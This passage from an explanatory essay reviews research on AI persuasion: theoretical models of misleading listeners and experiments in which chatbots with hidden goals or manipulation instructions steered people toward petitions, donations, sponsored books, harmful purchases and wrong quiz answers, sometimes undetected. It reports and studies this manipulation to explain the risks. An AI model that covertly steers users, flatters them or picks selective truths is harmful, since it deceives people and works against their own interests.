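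2. The claims are false and the listener can't check them. A chatbot shows Tom audited accounts for a private company. Someone has forged them, no public register covers the company, and Tom buys worthless shares.
3. Attention is limited. Priya has a lunch break in which to choose a builder, and she reads ten reviews that seem to come from ten customers. She has no time to find out that one AI wrote them all, and she hires a builder who ruins her roof.
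4. The listener gives near rewards too much weight. A chatbot offers Ben £100 tonight if he repays £160 next month. He understands the terms and accepts, although he would have refused if he had needed to decide a month earlier.
5. The cost falls on others. Aisha buys software for her employer. A sales chatbot correctly tells her that its product will save her an hour a week. It also costs £50,000 more than an equally good rival, but none of that comes out of her pay.

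A false claim seldom persuades unless something else has also gone wrong, because a careful listener discounts what she hears from someone who stands to gain from being believed. Tom believed the accounts because he thought an independent auditor had checked them.

Ben has the facts right. But suppose he counts anything he will gain or pay after today at 60% of its value. Tonight, the £160 repayment feels like £96, so borrowing £100 looks like a good deal. A month earlier, both amounts would have been in the future, and he would have compared £60 with £96 and refused. The chatbot gets him to act against his considered preferences just by making the offer at the right moment.

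Aisha benefits from her decision, so her incentives don't protect her employer. The people who cause this kind of loss can also bear some of it, as in the earlier example of a million people who each accept a deal that slightly harms everyone.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to study a chatbot's hidden bias. In each of 100 rounds, a Bayesian user tells the chatbot which of two answers she leans towards, and it replies with one piece of evidence. In some rounds, it picks the evidence that best supports the answer she has just given.

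One simulated user believed the chatbot was impartial. When the chatbot flattered her in every round and could invent evidence, she became at least 99% sure of the false answer in half the conversations. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made this less common but did not prevent it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention.

A second simulated user knew that the chatbot might be flattering her. She gradually learned how biased it was and discounted its evidence, which made her much less likely to be misled. But some levels of flattery still misled her more often than impartial answers would have, and she found selective truths harder to detect than made-up evidence. The chatbot was not promoting any particular belief, so an assistant could mislead people this way without anyone intending it.

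Priya's case resembles one that Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin analyse in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*. Their listener knows how reliable each message is but wrongly assumes the messages are independent. In one example with two possible answers, a speaker tries to make her at least two-thirds sure of the wrong one. With a single message, he can succeed a third of the time.

With ten messages, each right 60% of the time, a persuader can mislead a listener two-thirds of the time. He coordinates the messages so that all ten are right in a third of cases and exactly six are wrong in the rest. Each message is still right 60% of the time, but whenever they split six to four, the listener believes the majority, which is wrong. With enough messages, he can lead her to almost any belief. This is a worst case, because he controls all the messages and she never suspects that they are linked.

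### What protects people

Feedback helps people find out whom to trust, but it can be slow. Suppose an honest adviser's tips succeed 60% of the time and a dishonest one's succeed 40% of the time. A client who starts out undecided becomes about 95% sure that her adviser is dishonest once she has seen seven more failures than successes. That takes 35 tips on average, which is five weeks if she gets a tip every day but most of her working life if she makes one investment a year.

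A speaker who deals with the same client repeatedly also has a reason to be honest. Let $g$ be what he gains by deceiving her once, $q$ the chance that she finds out, and $F$ the value of her future business, which he loses if she does. He profits from deceiving her if $g > qF$. Suppose a bank could earn £500 by deceiving a client whose future business is worth £1,000. The bank would profit if she had a 30% chance of finding out, because its expected loss would be £300, but not if she had a 60% chance, which would raise the expected loss to £600.

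Talking to the same source repeatedly may leave an unsuspecting person worse off. In the simulations, a user who thought the chatbot was impartial could become more certain of a falsehood with every round.

Accountability means that a dishonest speaker risks fines, lawsuits or dismissal, which can make claims worth believing. It can also make people consider costs that fall on others, for example if Aisha's employer asks her to justify expensive purchases. But it has little effect on a speaker whom nobody can identify. A duty to disclose doesn't ensure that the listener benefits much either. The prosecutor obeys such a duty, yet the judge is right no more often than if she had ignored him.

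Second opinions can be very effective in theory. Suppose two advisers both know the truth but have different biases. Wolitzky explains that if some choice would be bad for both advisers, a listener can get the truth by making that choice whenever the advisers disagree. In practice, it may be enough for each adviser to expect the other to contradict a lie.

This protection is weaker when the second adviser is likely to make the same mistakes. If $n$ advisers' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, their combined opinion is worth roughly as much as that of

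$$\frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

independent advisers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three leading AI models on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By this formula, asking all three is worth about 1.2 independent opinions. Among human forecasters the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3, and three people whose errors correlate at 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

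Other tests of AI models support the same conclusion. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models judging the same items provided about as much information as two independent models would. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more closely correlated among more accurate models, so this problem may not disappear as models improve.

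These correlations are between honest mistakes. A different company's model probably has no instructions to sell the bank's fund, so the saver could usefully ask it about the bank's recommendation. That model is less likely to correct a misconception that most models share.

These safeguards help least with one-off, irreversible choices. If the saver transfers her whole pension once, she can't use the result to choose better next time, and an adviser who will never deal with her again has no future business to lose. Holding him accountable may come too late if he has already spent the money. She is left with the time before she decides, when she can still check the claims and ask someone else. Someone who wants to cheat her therefore has good reason to hurry her, and a mandatory cooling-off period can protect her even if it provides no new information.

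### People are not Bayesian

One objection is that real people don't reason like Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, even when the stakes are higher. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested 1,236 students in Nairobi on problems that people often get wrong. In one problem, 1% of women in one age group have breast cancer. A screening test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. The students had to estimate the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. The correct answer is about 8%, but people usually guess far higher.

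Some students could win $1.30 for a correct answer and others $130, which was more than a typical month's income for them. Students offered the larger prize spent about 40% more time on the problems, but their answers were little or no better. Between 40% and 90% of their answers were still wrong, depending on the task. So people can respond to incentives by trying harder and still make the same mistake, and larger prizes in a paid quiz might not protect players from an AI that steers them towards wrong answers. However, the students had to work alone, whereas someone with a month's income at stake can usually ask for help or delay the decision.

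Reasoning badly doesn't always make people easier to exploit. Kobayashi (2025), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, returns to the prosecutor but lets the judge react too much or too little to evidence. If the evidence justifies a probability of guilt $q$, she instead believes

$$\alpha q + (1 - \alpha)p$$

where $p$ is the 30% she started with. An $\alpha$ of 1 makes her Bayesian, a lower value means that she underreacts, and a higher value means that she overreacts. The table shows what happens when the prosecutor knows how she reacts and chooses the best investigation for his purposes. It also includes two extremes that de Clippel and Zhang (2020) discuss in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*: a listener who never changes her mind, who is the worst for the speaker, and one who believes whatever he suggests, who is the best.

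| Judge | Convicts | Is right |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes her mind | 0% | 70% |
| Underreacts ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 43% | 87% |
| Bayesian ($\alpha = 1$) | 60% | 70% |
| Overreacts ($\alpha = 1.5$) | 69% | 61% |
| Believes whatever the prosecutor suggests | 100% | 30% |

The judge who underreacts to evidence is right more often than the Bayesian judge, because the prosecutor has to produce stronger evidence to convince her. The judge who overreacts does worse than if she had listened to nobody, even though the prosecutor told no lies and she knew what he wanted. The guarantee that listening does no harm on average therefore fails for people who overreact to evidence.

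Scepticism also protects people less reliably when the speaker can try repeatedly. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) finds that a speaker often gains by giving information in stages to a listener who underreacts, though this never helps against a Bayesian. The stages have to suit the listener, since a two-stage plan in Kobayashi's example backfires against the judge who underreacts. A chatbot that can see how someone responds to each message could find out what works on them.

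The threshold model assumes only that people act when something seems worthwhile enough to them, so it doesn't rely on Bayes' rule. People can also distrust a salesman on commission without using Bayes' rule, provided they know about the commission. The $p/t$ limit, however, applies only to rational listeners. If a chatbot persuaded 60% of savers to switch when the limit was a third, we would know that something had gone wrong, but not whether the chatbot had deceived them or they had read too much into true statements.

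## Experiments in which AI moved people to sign and to give

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how AI changes opinions in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, where 19 AI models argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 people. According to AISI's summary of the study, *How do AI models persuade?*, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted how far it moved opinions, while tailoring messages to each person added less than one percentage point. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale and made more claims.

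### The petition experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues measured actions as well as opinions in their two petition experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. Each participant first rated one of eight real petitions and the organisation behind it. The petitions included calls for proportional voting, better treatment of mother pigs, and the right to work for people seeking asylum. The researchers replaced two of the eight for the second experiment.

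Participants then chatted with an AI for about seven minutes. For roughly four in five, the AI had instructions to get them to sign without revealing this aim. The rest, the control group, talked to an AI about fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners.

Afterwards, everyone rated the petition again and had the chance to sign it. Signing meant opening a separate page, entering their name and email address, agreeing to receive updates from the organisation and clicking a button. They could stop at any point. The control group got the same request and the same page, so access to the link doesn't explain the AI's effect.

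In the first experiment, participants also received a bonus of 50p, £1, £2 or £4 and could give any of it to the organisation. They could raise more for it by clicking the screen up to 100 times, at 3p a click. Finally, they could redirect the money raised to GiveWell, which evaluates charities. In the second experiment, they chose whether 25p of charity money went to the organisation, to GiveWell or to neither.

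| Outcome | What it took from the participant | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | A minute or so, a name and an email address | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Donating from the bonus | Money they could have kept | +£0.08 | Not measured |
| Clicking to raise money | Tedious effort | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |
| Directing charity money to the organisation | Nothing | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |

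Of these actions, only donating left participants with less money. The extra 8p was about 5% of the average bonus. When the bonus was £2 or £4, people gave an extra 12p, or about 4%, so the extra amount grew with the bonus. But even £4 was only 20 minutes' pay at the study's rate of about £12 an hour.

The clicking result is fragile. The extra clicks raised about 7p per person. Much of the effect came from a single petition about child poverty, and without it the effect is no longer statistically significant. Clicking was also the only outcome that took sustained effort, so the result gives a slight reason to doubt that harder actions will follow as readily as signatures.

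The AI added more signatures in the second experiment than in the first, and new persuasion strategies don't fully explain the increase. Both experiments included an AI instructed to give facts about the issue, and its effect also rose, from about 12 points to 16.2. Newer models, different petitions or different participants may account for the rest.

Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other randomised experiments on petitions and found that the AI's effects were similar to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages. The earlier studies differ too much for an exact ranking.

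### Eight ways to ask for a signature

The second experiment compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 participants each.

| Strategy | What the AI tried to do | Extra signatures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Use any of the strategies below as it saw fit | 23.7 |
| If-then plans | Get the participant to decide when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Growing commitment | Move from shared values to a stated intention, then a pledge | 20.6 |
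| Emotion | Arouse empathy and moral outrage | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Identity | Describe the participant as someone who acts on their values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Get the participant to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Impact | Show what one person's action achieves | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | Give evidence that the cause is important and urgent | 16.2 |

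The strategies differed by more than chance would explain, but even the weakest added 16 points. An AI that only gave facts about the issue got about four-fifths as many extra signatures as the other strategies did on average, so most of the effect didn't require emotional pressure or a series of pledges.

The features the eight conversations shared may therefore matter more than their differences. In each, an AI discussed a cause for several minutes and encouraged the participant to act. Some participants may have signed because refusing felt awkward after a friendly conversation, or because they thought the researchers wanted them to. The experiment had no group that read a leaflet about the petition, and none in which the AI simply asked once, so we can't tell how many signatures depended on skilful conversation.

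### Why the effects on opinions and signatures differ

Some versions of the AI changed support for the petitions much more than others did, but they did not get correspondingly more signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment (five AI models, each with three kinds of instruction), the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second, it was 0.18.

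Both correlations are close to zero, but they come from too few data points to rule out a substantial relationship. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55 in the first experiment and from −0.60 to 0.79 in the second. The strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which leaves little variation for opinion change to explain.

These results also don't show that a person's opinion is irrelevant to whether they sign, because each data point is an average over hundreds of people. Suppose half the participants support a petition. In the control group, 36% of supporters and 6% of the others sign, or 21% overall. Two AI strategies each raise these figures to 70% and 12%, or 41% overall, but one changes many people's opinions and the other hardly changes any. Opinion change seems to make no difference when we compare the strategies, even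 though a supporter is nearly six times as likely to sign as anyone else under either one.

Better evidence comes from comparing two versions of the AI in the first experiment. The one that concentrated on facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standardised units, while the one given instructions picked at random from a list of 200 raised it by 0.07. Although the fact-focused AI had nearly three times the effect on opinion, it raised signing by about 12 points, compared with about 13 for the other.

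Participants' reports of how much they had learned fit this pattern. Versions of the AI that participants said taught them more also changed opinions more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations between reported learning and extra signatures were −0.15 and −0.16. These figures are based on the same 15 and eight data points, but the first two correlations are strong enough that chance is unlikely to explain them.

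The AI's effects on opinions and on actions also appeared mainly in different people. Support rose mostly among participants who had not already supported the petition strongly, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who had. In the first experiment, the researchers counted people as prior supporters if they scored above 5 on a seven-point scale before the conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that the rating scale's upper limit did not explain the difference. They checked because supporters who started at 7 couldn't give a higher rating afterwards, which could have hidden a change in their opinions.

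The AI persuaded some unconvinced people, but few of them signed. It also got people who already agreed to sign, which is mobilisation rather than persuasion. A person's opinion therefore mattered a good deal to whether they acted, even though changes in opinion did not predict which version of the AI would get the most signatures.

### How many signatures can the change in opinion explain?

About 21% of people would have signed anyway, and the AI raised that share to about 40%, according to *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on AISI's research. This increase matches the 19.7-point effect in the second experiment.

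The simpler formula for the persuasion rate, which applies when the conversation is compulsory, gives

$$f = \frac{0.197}{1 - 0.21} \approx 0.25$$

The AI therefore persuaded about 25% of the people who would not otherwise have signed. The letter that promised to tell Michigan voters' neighbours whether they had voted worked on about 11% of those who would not otherwise have voted, and cash for vaccination in Sweden worked on about 15% of those who would not otherwise have been vaccinated. Voting and getting vaccinated both took much more trouble than signing a petition.

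The control group's rate also allows a better estimate of how much of this the change in opinion can explain. In the threshold model, if 21% sign without persuasion, the threshold $c$ is about 0.81 standard deviations above the average willingness to sign.

Measured support rose by 0.15 standard deviations. If willingness to sign rose by the same amount, the share who signed would be

$$1 - \Phi(0.81 - 0.15) \approx 26\%$$

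That is about 5 points, a quarter of the actual increase. To reach 40%, the AI would have had to raise willingness to sign by about 0.55 standard deviations, nearly four times the increase in support.

Even 5 points is a high estimate, because willingness to sign depends partly on things other than support for the cause, such as how people feel about charity emails. If support and willingness correlate at 0.4, a rise of 0.15 in support would raise willingness by 0.06, which would add less than 2 points.

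The same average could also come from large changes in a minority of participants. If the AI raised support by 0.75 in a random fifth of participants and left everyone else's unchanged, the average increase would still be 0.15, and the effect on signing would still be only about 5 points.

The evidence does not fit well with the explanation that the AI changed the opinions of only those people who were just short of signing. In principle, an average change of 0.06 could produce all the extra signatures this way, with most participants' opinions unchanged. But the people closest to signing were probably existing supporters, and the AI increased support mainly among everyone else.

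Something else that participants thought or felt may account for the remaining signatures. The survey measured how much people supported the petition, not whether they wanted to sign it that day. By Ajzen and Fishbein's argument, wanting to sign would have been the better predictor. A supporter might rate the petition the same after the conversation as before, but now think that signing it is worth a minute of her time.

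### AI against debaters and fundraisers

These experiments did not compare AI with human persuaders, but Hackenburg and colleagues did in four other experiments, three on opinions and one on donations. Participants chatted by text and did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI.

The 56 debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing to the AI, 43 of them returned for about eight more hours of training, in which they practised against it and could see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. They then made more claims, but the AI still moved opinions 4.1 points further than they did.

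The AI's speed was a large part of its advantage. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the trained debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with opinion change as accurate ones, and participants were little better than chance at telling when their partner had made things up. A dishonest persuader could therefore also benefit from making many claims, although these experiments did not test how people act on false ones.

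The donation experiment pitted Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising company. Between 2016 and 2023, the company raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children from 22,583 donors. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour and again offered prizes. They told Claude to focus on what individual donations achieve.

After a conversation of about ten minutes, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

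| Fundraiser | Extra donated per person, compared with the control group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Professional canvassers | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |

Claude raised 14.7p more than the canvassers did. Its effect was about three times theirs, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be as small as 1.5p or as large as 11.6p. The 14.7p difference is more certain, with a confidence interval of 11.3p to 18.1p.

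Most of Claude's lead came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was 6 points higher with Claude than with the canvassers. Even at the full £1 each, those extra donors would account for only 6p of the 14.7p lead. The rest came from people who would have given something to a canvasser but gave more to Claude. As with the petitions, much of the AI's effect came from getting more from people who were already willing.

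Participants also rated Claude higher on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about. The largest differences were in helping people plan when and how to act and in leading them to commit, although Claude's instructions were only to talk about the impact of donations. We can't tell from these ratings what caused the gifts, because someone who has just decided to give may remember the whole conversation as more convincing.

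The experiment gave Claude an important advantage because the canvassers, who make their living by talking, had to type. They could not paste in prewritten text or begin a reply while waiting for the other person to finish, but these limits did not hinder Claude. In the debating experiments, the AI's advantage vanished when it had to write at human speed, but the donation experiment had no slowed-down version. We therefore don't know whether Claude would have beaten a canvasser on the phone or at someone's front door.

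The money also came from the researchers, as an unexpected bonus. Participants decided how much of it to keep, and people probably give away such money more easily than their own. AppcoUK's real donors had given Save the Children about £36 each on average, so the canvassers were used to asking for much more than the experiment allowed.

### Months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. About four and a half months after their conversations, those who had talked about Save the Children received another £1 and again chose how much to donate. Neither Claude nor the canvassers now had a detectable effect. People who had talked to Claude gave an estimated 1.4p more than those who had talked to a canvasser, with a confidence interval from 2.2p less to 5.0p more.

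The follow-up doesn't show why the effect disappeared. People may have forgotten the arguments, or some may have felt that they had already done their part. The control group was also small, with 341 people in the original experiment, so the follow-up could have missed a lasting effect of a few pence. There was also no clear sign that donors regretted their first donation and gave less the second time as a result.

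The effects on opinion faded too.

| Who tried to persuade them | Effect on opinion just after the conversation | Effect after 5 to 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| People | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, possibly chance |

Opinions probably change back fastest in the first weeks. Faisal reports that in one of the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the AI's effect remained after a month. In the later follow-up, about 14% remained after five to ten months. The two studies used different models and issues, so comparing them gives only a rough picture of the decline.

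The remaining 1.9 points is still evidence that some participants had changed their minds, because people who had only been polite to the researchers would have had little reason to continue many months later. A series of conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but these experiments did not test that.

The fading of an AI's influence protects people less when they have been persuaded to act than when they have only changed their opinions. The signatures still counted after participants had forgotten the arguments, and the charity kept the money. Likewise, if a saver agrees to a pension transfer during a conversation with a chatbot, it won't help her if the chatbot's influence fades after the transfer is complete. If the transfer takes long enough, she may lose interest before it goes through. Nobody in these experiments had to wait between the conversation and the first decision,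 so the results don't show how long a delay would have to be to protect people.

### What cheap actions can show about costly ones

The signatures and donations show that talk alone can change behaviour. After a few minutes' conversation with an AI that offered no payment and made no threats, many people signed or gave who would not otherwise have done so.

These experiments are weaker evidence that AI can get people to make sacrifices, because their requests had advantages that a request to move £20,000 lacks. Most people approve of signing a charity's petition and giving to Save the Children, and nobody in the experiments argued against either. Participants could also act at once, through a study they had reason to trust, and had very little to lose.

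We can roughly estimate how the effect might shrink by assuming that the AI raises willingness to act by the same 0.55 standard deviations for every action.

| Share who would act anyway | Share who act after talking to the AI | Extra people per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 40% | 190 |
| 2.3% | 7.4% | 51 |
| 0.13% | 0.7% | 6 |

An AI that gets 190 extra signatures from 1,000 people might therefore get only six of those people to take an action that almost nobody takes unprompted. The number may be even lower if people can see that they could lose a lot. Nobody in these experiments faced a serious loss, whether obvious or hidden, so we can't tell from the results how they would have reacted to one.

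To learn whether giving went against people's considered preferences, researchers could ask donors a week later whether they would make the same choice again.

Experiments could also vary how much people stand to lose. The first petition experiment did this on a small scale, with random bonuses of up to £4. If researchers asked some participants to give £1 of their own money and others £50, we could see how quickly the AI's influence falls as the stakes rise.

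If AI works mainly by mobilising people to act on what they already favour, rather than changing their opinions, the people most at risk are probably those already inclined towards a harmful action. Many people are inclined to help children or protect trees, but very few are inclined to give a stranger their bank password. But some harmful actions already tempt people. A man who has been trying to stop gambling may still want to place a bet, and our saver may have liked the risky fund for months without buying it. A chatbot might only have to raise the subject at the right time and suggest acting now, without changing either person's mind about what is attractive.

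## Experiments in which AI steered people towards worse choices for themselves

In the petition and fundraising experiments, the AI asked for things that most participants approved of. Other researchers have told AI to push people towards a particular fund, book or quiz answer, whether or not it was good for them. To show that AI can get people to act against their interests, such an experiment must show that the option was worse by their own standards and that they chose it because of the AI. It also matters how much they lost and whether they could have found out in time that the AI was misleading them.

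### Policies, funds and supplements

Akbulut and colleagues, who work mainly at Google DeepMind, ran the largest of these studies, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, such as letting the police use live facial recognition, or chose between two investment funds or two health supplements. About a third discussed the choice with the AI model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and was told to pursue it with manipulative techniques. Another third talked to the same model with the same kind of goal, but it was told not to deceive them or invent facts. The rest read cards that also favoured one side.

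Everyone then received two requests, one for a commitment in principle and one involving money. In the policy study, participants could say they would sign an anonymous petition and could give some of a £3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance study, the requests were the meeting with an adviser and the £1 stake described earlier. In the health study, they could ask to consult a health adviser and could give up some of their bonus for a few days' supply of the supplement.

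The table shows how many people did each of these things. Odds ratios relative to the cards are in brackets. The rows on changing sides include only people who started on the other side.

| | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Policy: agreed to sign | 34% | 39% (1.25) | 40% (1.34) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
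| Finance: changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| Health: changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

In the policy study, the AI clearly increased willingness to sign but not donations. In the finance study, more people staked money, but requests for an adviser did not clearly increase. In the health study, the AI told to manipulate changed some preferences, but neither version of the AI had a detectable effect on what people did.

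The contrast between signing and donating is weaker than it looks. The odds ratios are almost the same, but far fewer people donated, so the estimate for donations is less precise (its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.99 to 1.58 for the AI told to manipulate). If we combine the two AI groups, chance alone would produce a gap in donations at least this large about 4% of the time. That calculation doesn't adjust for the number of outcomes tested, so it is only weak evidence that the AI increased donations.

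Opinion change probably explains more of the signatures here than in the earlier petition experiments. Each participant saw a petition that matched their final opinion, and a signature counted only if the petition was on the side the AI or the cards had favoured. If nobody who started on that side left it, about 77% of people ended up on it after talking to the AI told to manipulate, against 69% after reading the cards. If people in both groups were equally willing to sign petitions they agreed with, this difference alone would raise signing from about 34% to 38%, more than half of the observed increase.

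The staked bonuses are poor evidence of harm. Participants staked their money on the strategy they finally chose, even if the AI had argued against it, so the extra stakes may show only that talking to an AI made people more confident. Staking may also have been a reasonable bet, as we saw earlier, and no one could have believed they would lose more than 50p.

The researchers did not make either option worse than the other. They assigned the AI to argue for either fund, and each supplement had its own drawback, such as working slowly or leaving people groggy the next morning. A participant the AI persuaded may therefore have made a choice that suited her just as well. Participants would have found it hard to check, because the funds, supplements and campaign groups were all invented and those in the policy study could not leave the browser window.

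The results in health may be weak partly because of the cards the AI was compared with. They looked like reviews from a focus group and changed more opinions than the cards in the other two studies. Participants also found the AI less knowledgeable and more repetitive about health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have made it stick too closely to the information in its instructions.

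### Manipulative techniques and their success

Akbulut and colleagues used a second AI as a judge to look for eight manipulative techniques in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. The judge found at least one technique in 30.3% of the model's replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. These rates are approximate because the judge, which correctly judged 95% of clear examples, agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include borderline cases.

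More than tripling the number of manipulative replies made no clear difference to how many people changed sides, signed or donated. Conversations in which the AI appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to succeed, while those in which it disparaged another group or cast doubt on other sources were more likely to change opinions. These correlations don't show that frightening people backfires, because the AI may have tried fear mainly on people who were already resisting.

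Results also differed between countries. Participants in India were more likely to take the requested actions in the policy and health studies, although fewer of them strengthened their initial opinions. These comparisons combine people who talked to the AI with people who read the cards, so they don't show that AI is more persuasive in India.

### Hypothetical purchases and personal problems

Sabour and colleagues gave 233 people scenarios about either purchases or personal problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. In one scenario, an imaginary user wants to buy a fitness tracker on a fixed budget. One tracker meets the user's needs. Another may not exist, a third has unnecessary features and costs too much, and the last is cheap to buy but needs a subscription that eventually takes the total over budget. In the personal scenarios, such as a quarrel with a close friend,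 the harmful options were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

Participants rated the options, talked to one of three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. A neutral version tried to help. A manipulative version secretly promoted one of the harmful options. It scored 100 points for that option, 50 for another harmful one and none for the good one. The third version also had a list of manipulation strategies from psychology. The table shows how often participants switched to a harmful option.

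| | Neutral AI | AI with a hidden goal | AI with a hidden goal and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 35.8% | 62.3% | 59.6% |
| Personal problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

These figures come from the paper's abstract. In the results section, Sabour and colleagues report 28.3% for purchases with the neutral AI and 61.4% with the AI that had a hidden goal. The hidden goal therefore added 27 percentage points according to the abstract, or 33 according to the results section.

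Participants rated products for a fictional user and nobody bought anything, so no real money was at stake. A tracker that exceeds the user's budget is clearly a bad choice for that user, but the researchers had written the budget, and participants had little reason to stick to it as they would to their own. In the personal scenarios, it is less clear which options were bad, because the researchers ranked them by what psychologists have found to be good for mental health, and a participant might sincerely disagree.

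The products had no brand names, so participants could not look them up. But the descriptions included warning signs. For example, the tracker that might not exist could only be pre-ordered from the supplier's own website and had few or no reviews. People evidently gave such signs less weight when a helpful-sounding AI recommended the product, though they might have taken them more seriously if they had been spending their own money.

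As in the policy study, the version with explicit psychological strategies was not clearly more successful than the version with only a hidden goal. In the purchase scenarios, 29% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in the version with strategies, compared with 13% for the other. Most people still called both versions helpful. Someone who wanted to steer customers this way would therefore need little expertise in manipulation, because giving the model a hidden goal was enough.

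### Quiz takers paid to be right

People's own standards are much clearer in an experiment by Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, which is often cited under the name of co-author Philipp Schoenegger. In it, 888 people earned money for correct answers to a ten-question quiz on trivia, common illusions and forecasts. Each question had two possible answers.

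Some people took the quiz alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct answer or the wrong one. The human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker gave the answer they had argued for.

| The persuader argued for | Followed Claude | Followed a paid human |
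|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Claude talked people into wrong answers about 10 percentage points more often than paid humans did. The 45.7% includes people who would have been wrong anyway. People working alone must have got more than 11% of the questions wrong, because Claude raised accuracy when it argued for the correct answer. Claude's deception therefore lowered accuracy by less than about 34 points.

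Claude left the quiz takers worse off by their own standards, because they wanted to be right and stood to earn money for it, and Claude made them wrong more often. But they lost only part of a quiz reward. The rules also barred them from searching the web, which would have settled most trivia questions in seconds. The forecasting questions are closer to an investment decision, because nobody could have looked up the answers.

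Half of the advice pointed to the wrong answer, so a quiz taker who knew this would have done best to ignore it all. The researchers had told quiz takers only that the advice might or might not be helpful. On average across the table's two rows, people answered about 71% of questions correctly with Claude and 75% with a human persuader. Claude was the more persuasive adviser, but it left people slightly worse off overall because its skill at deceiving them outweighed its skill at helping them.

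Claude's influence declined over the ten questions, while the human persuaders' did not. Liu and colleagues think people came to see that the AI was unreliable. This fits the earlier point that feedback protects people who make many small decisions.

### Shopping assistants and sponsored products

Companies that sell advertising have a reason to steer customers without telling them. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) tested an early version of this with a GPT-4 assistant that asked shoppers about their preferences and then subtly favoured one product. Talking to the assistant significantly changed what people chose.

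Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran a much more realistic test. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495, and told them they would receive it. A fifth of the books on display, picked at random, were "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search engine and others a chatbot running on one of five leading AI models.

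| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books shown first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

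The detection score is an average across participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were, or zero if they noticed no bias. Most low scores came from people who noticed nothing. When the chatbot promoted books openly, only 22% reported any bias, but those who did usually knew which book it had favoured.

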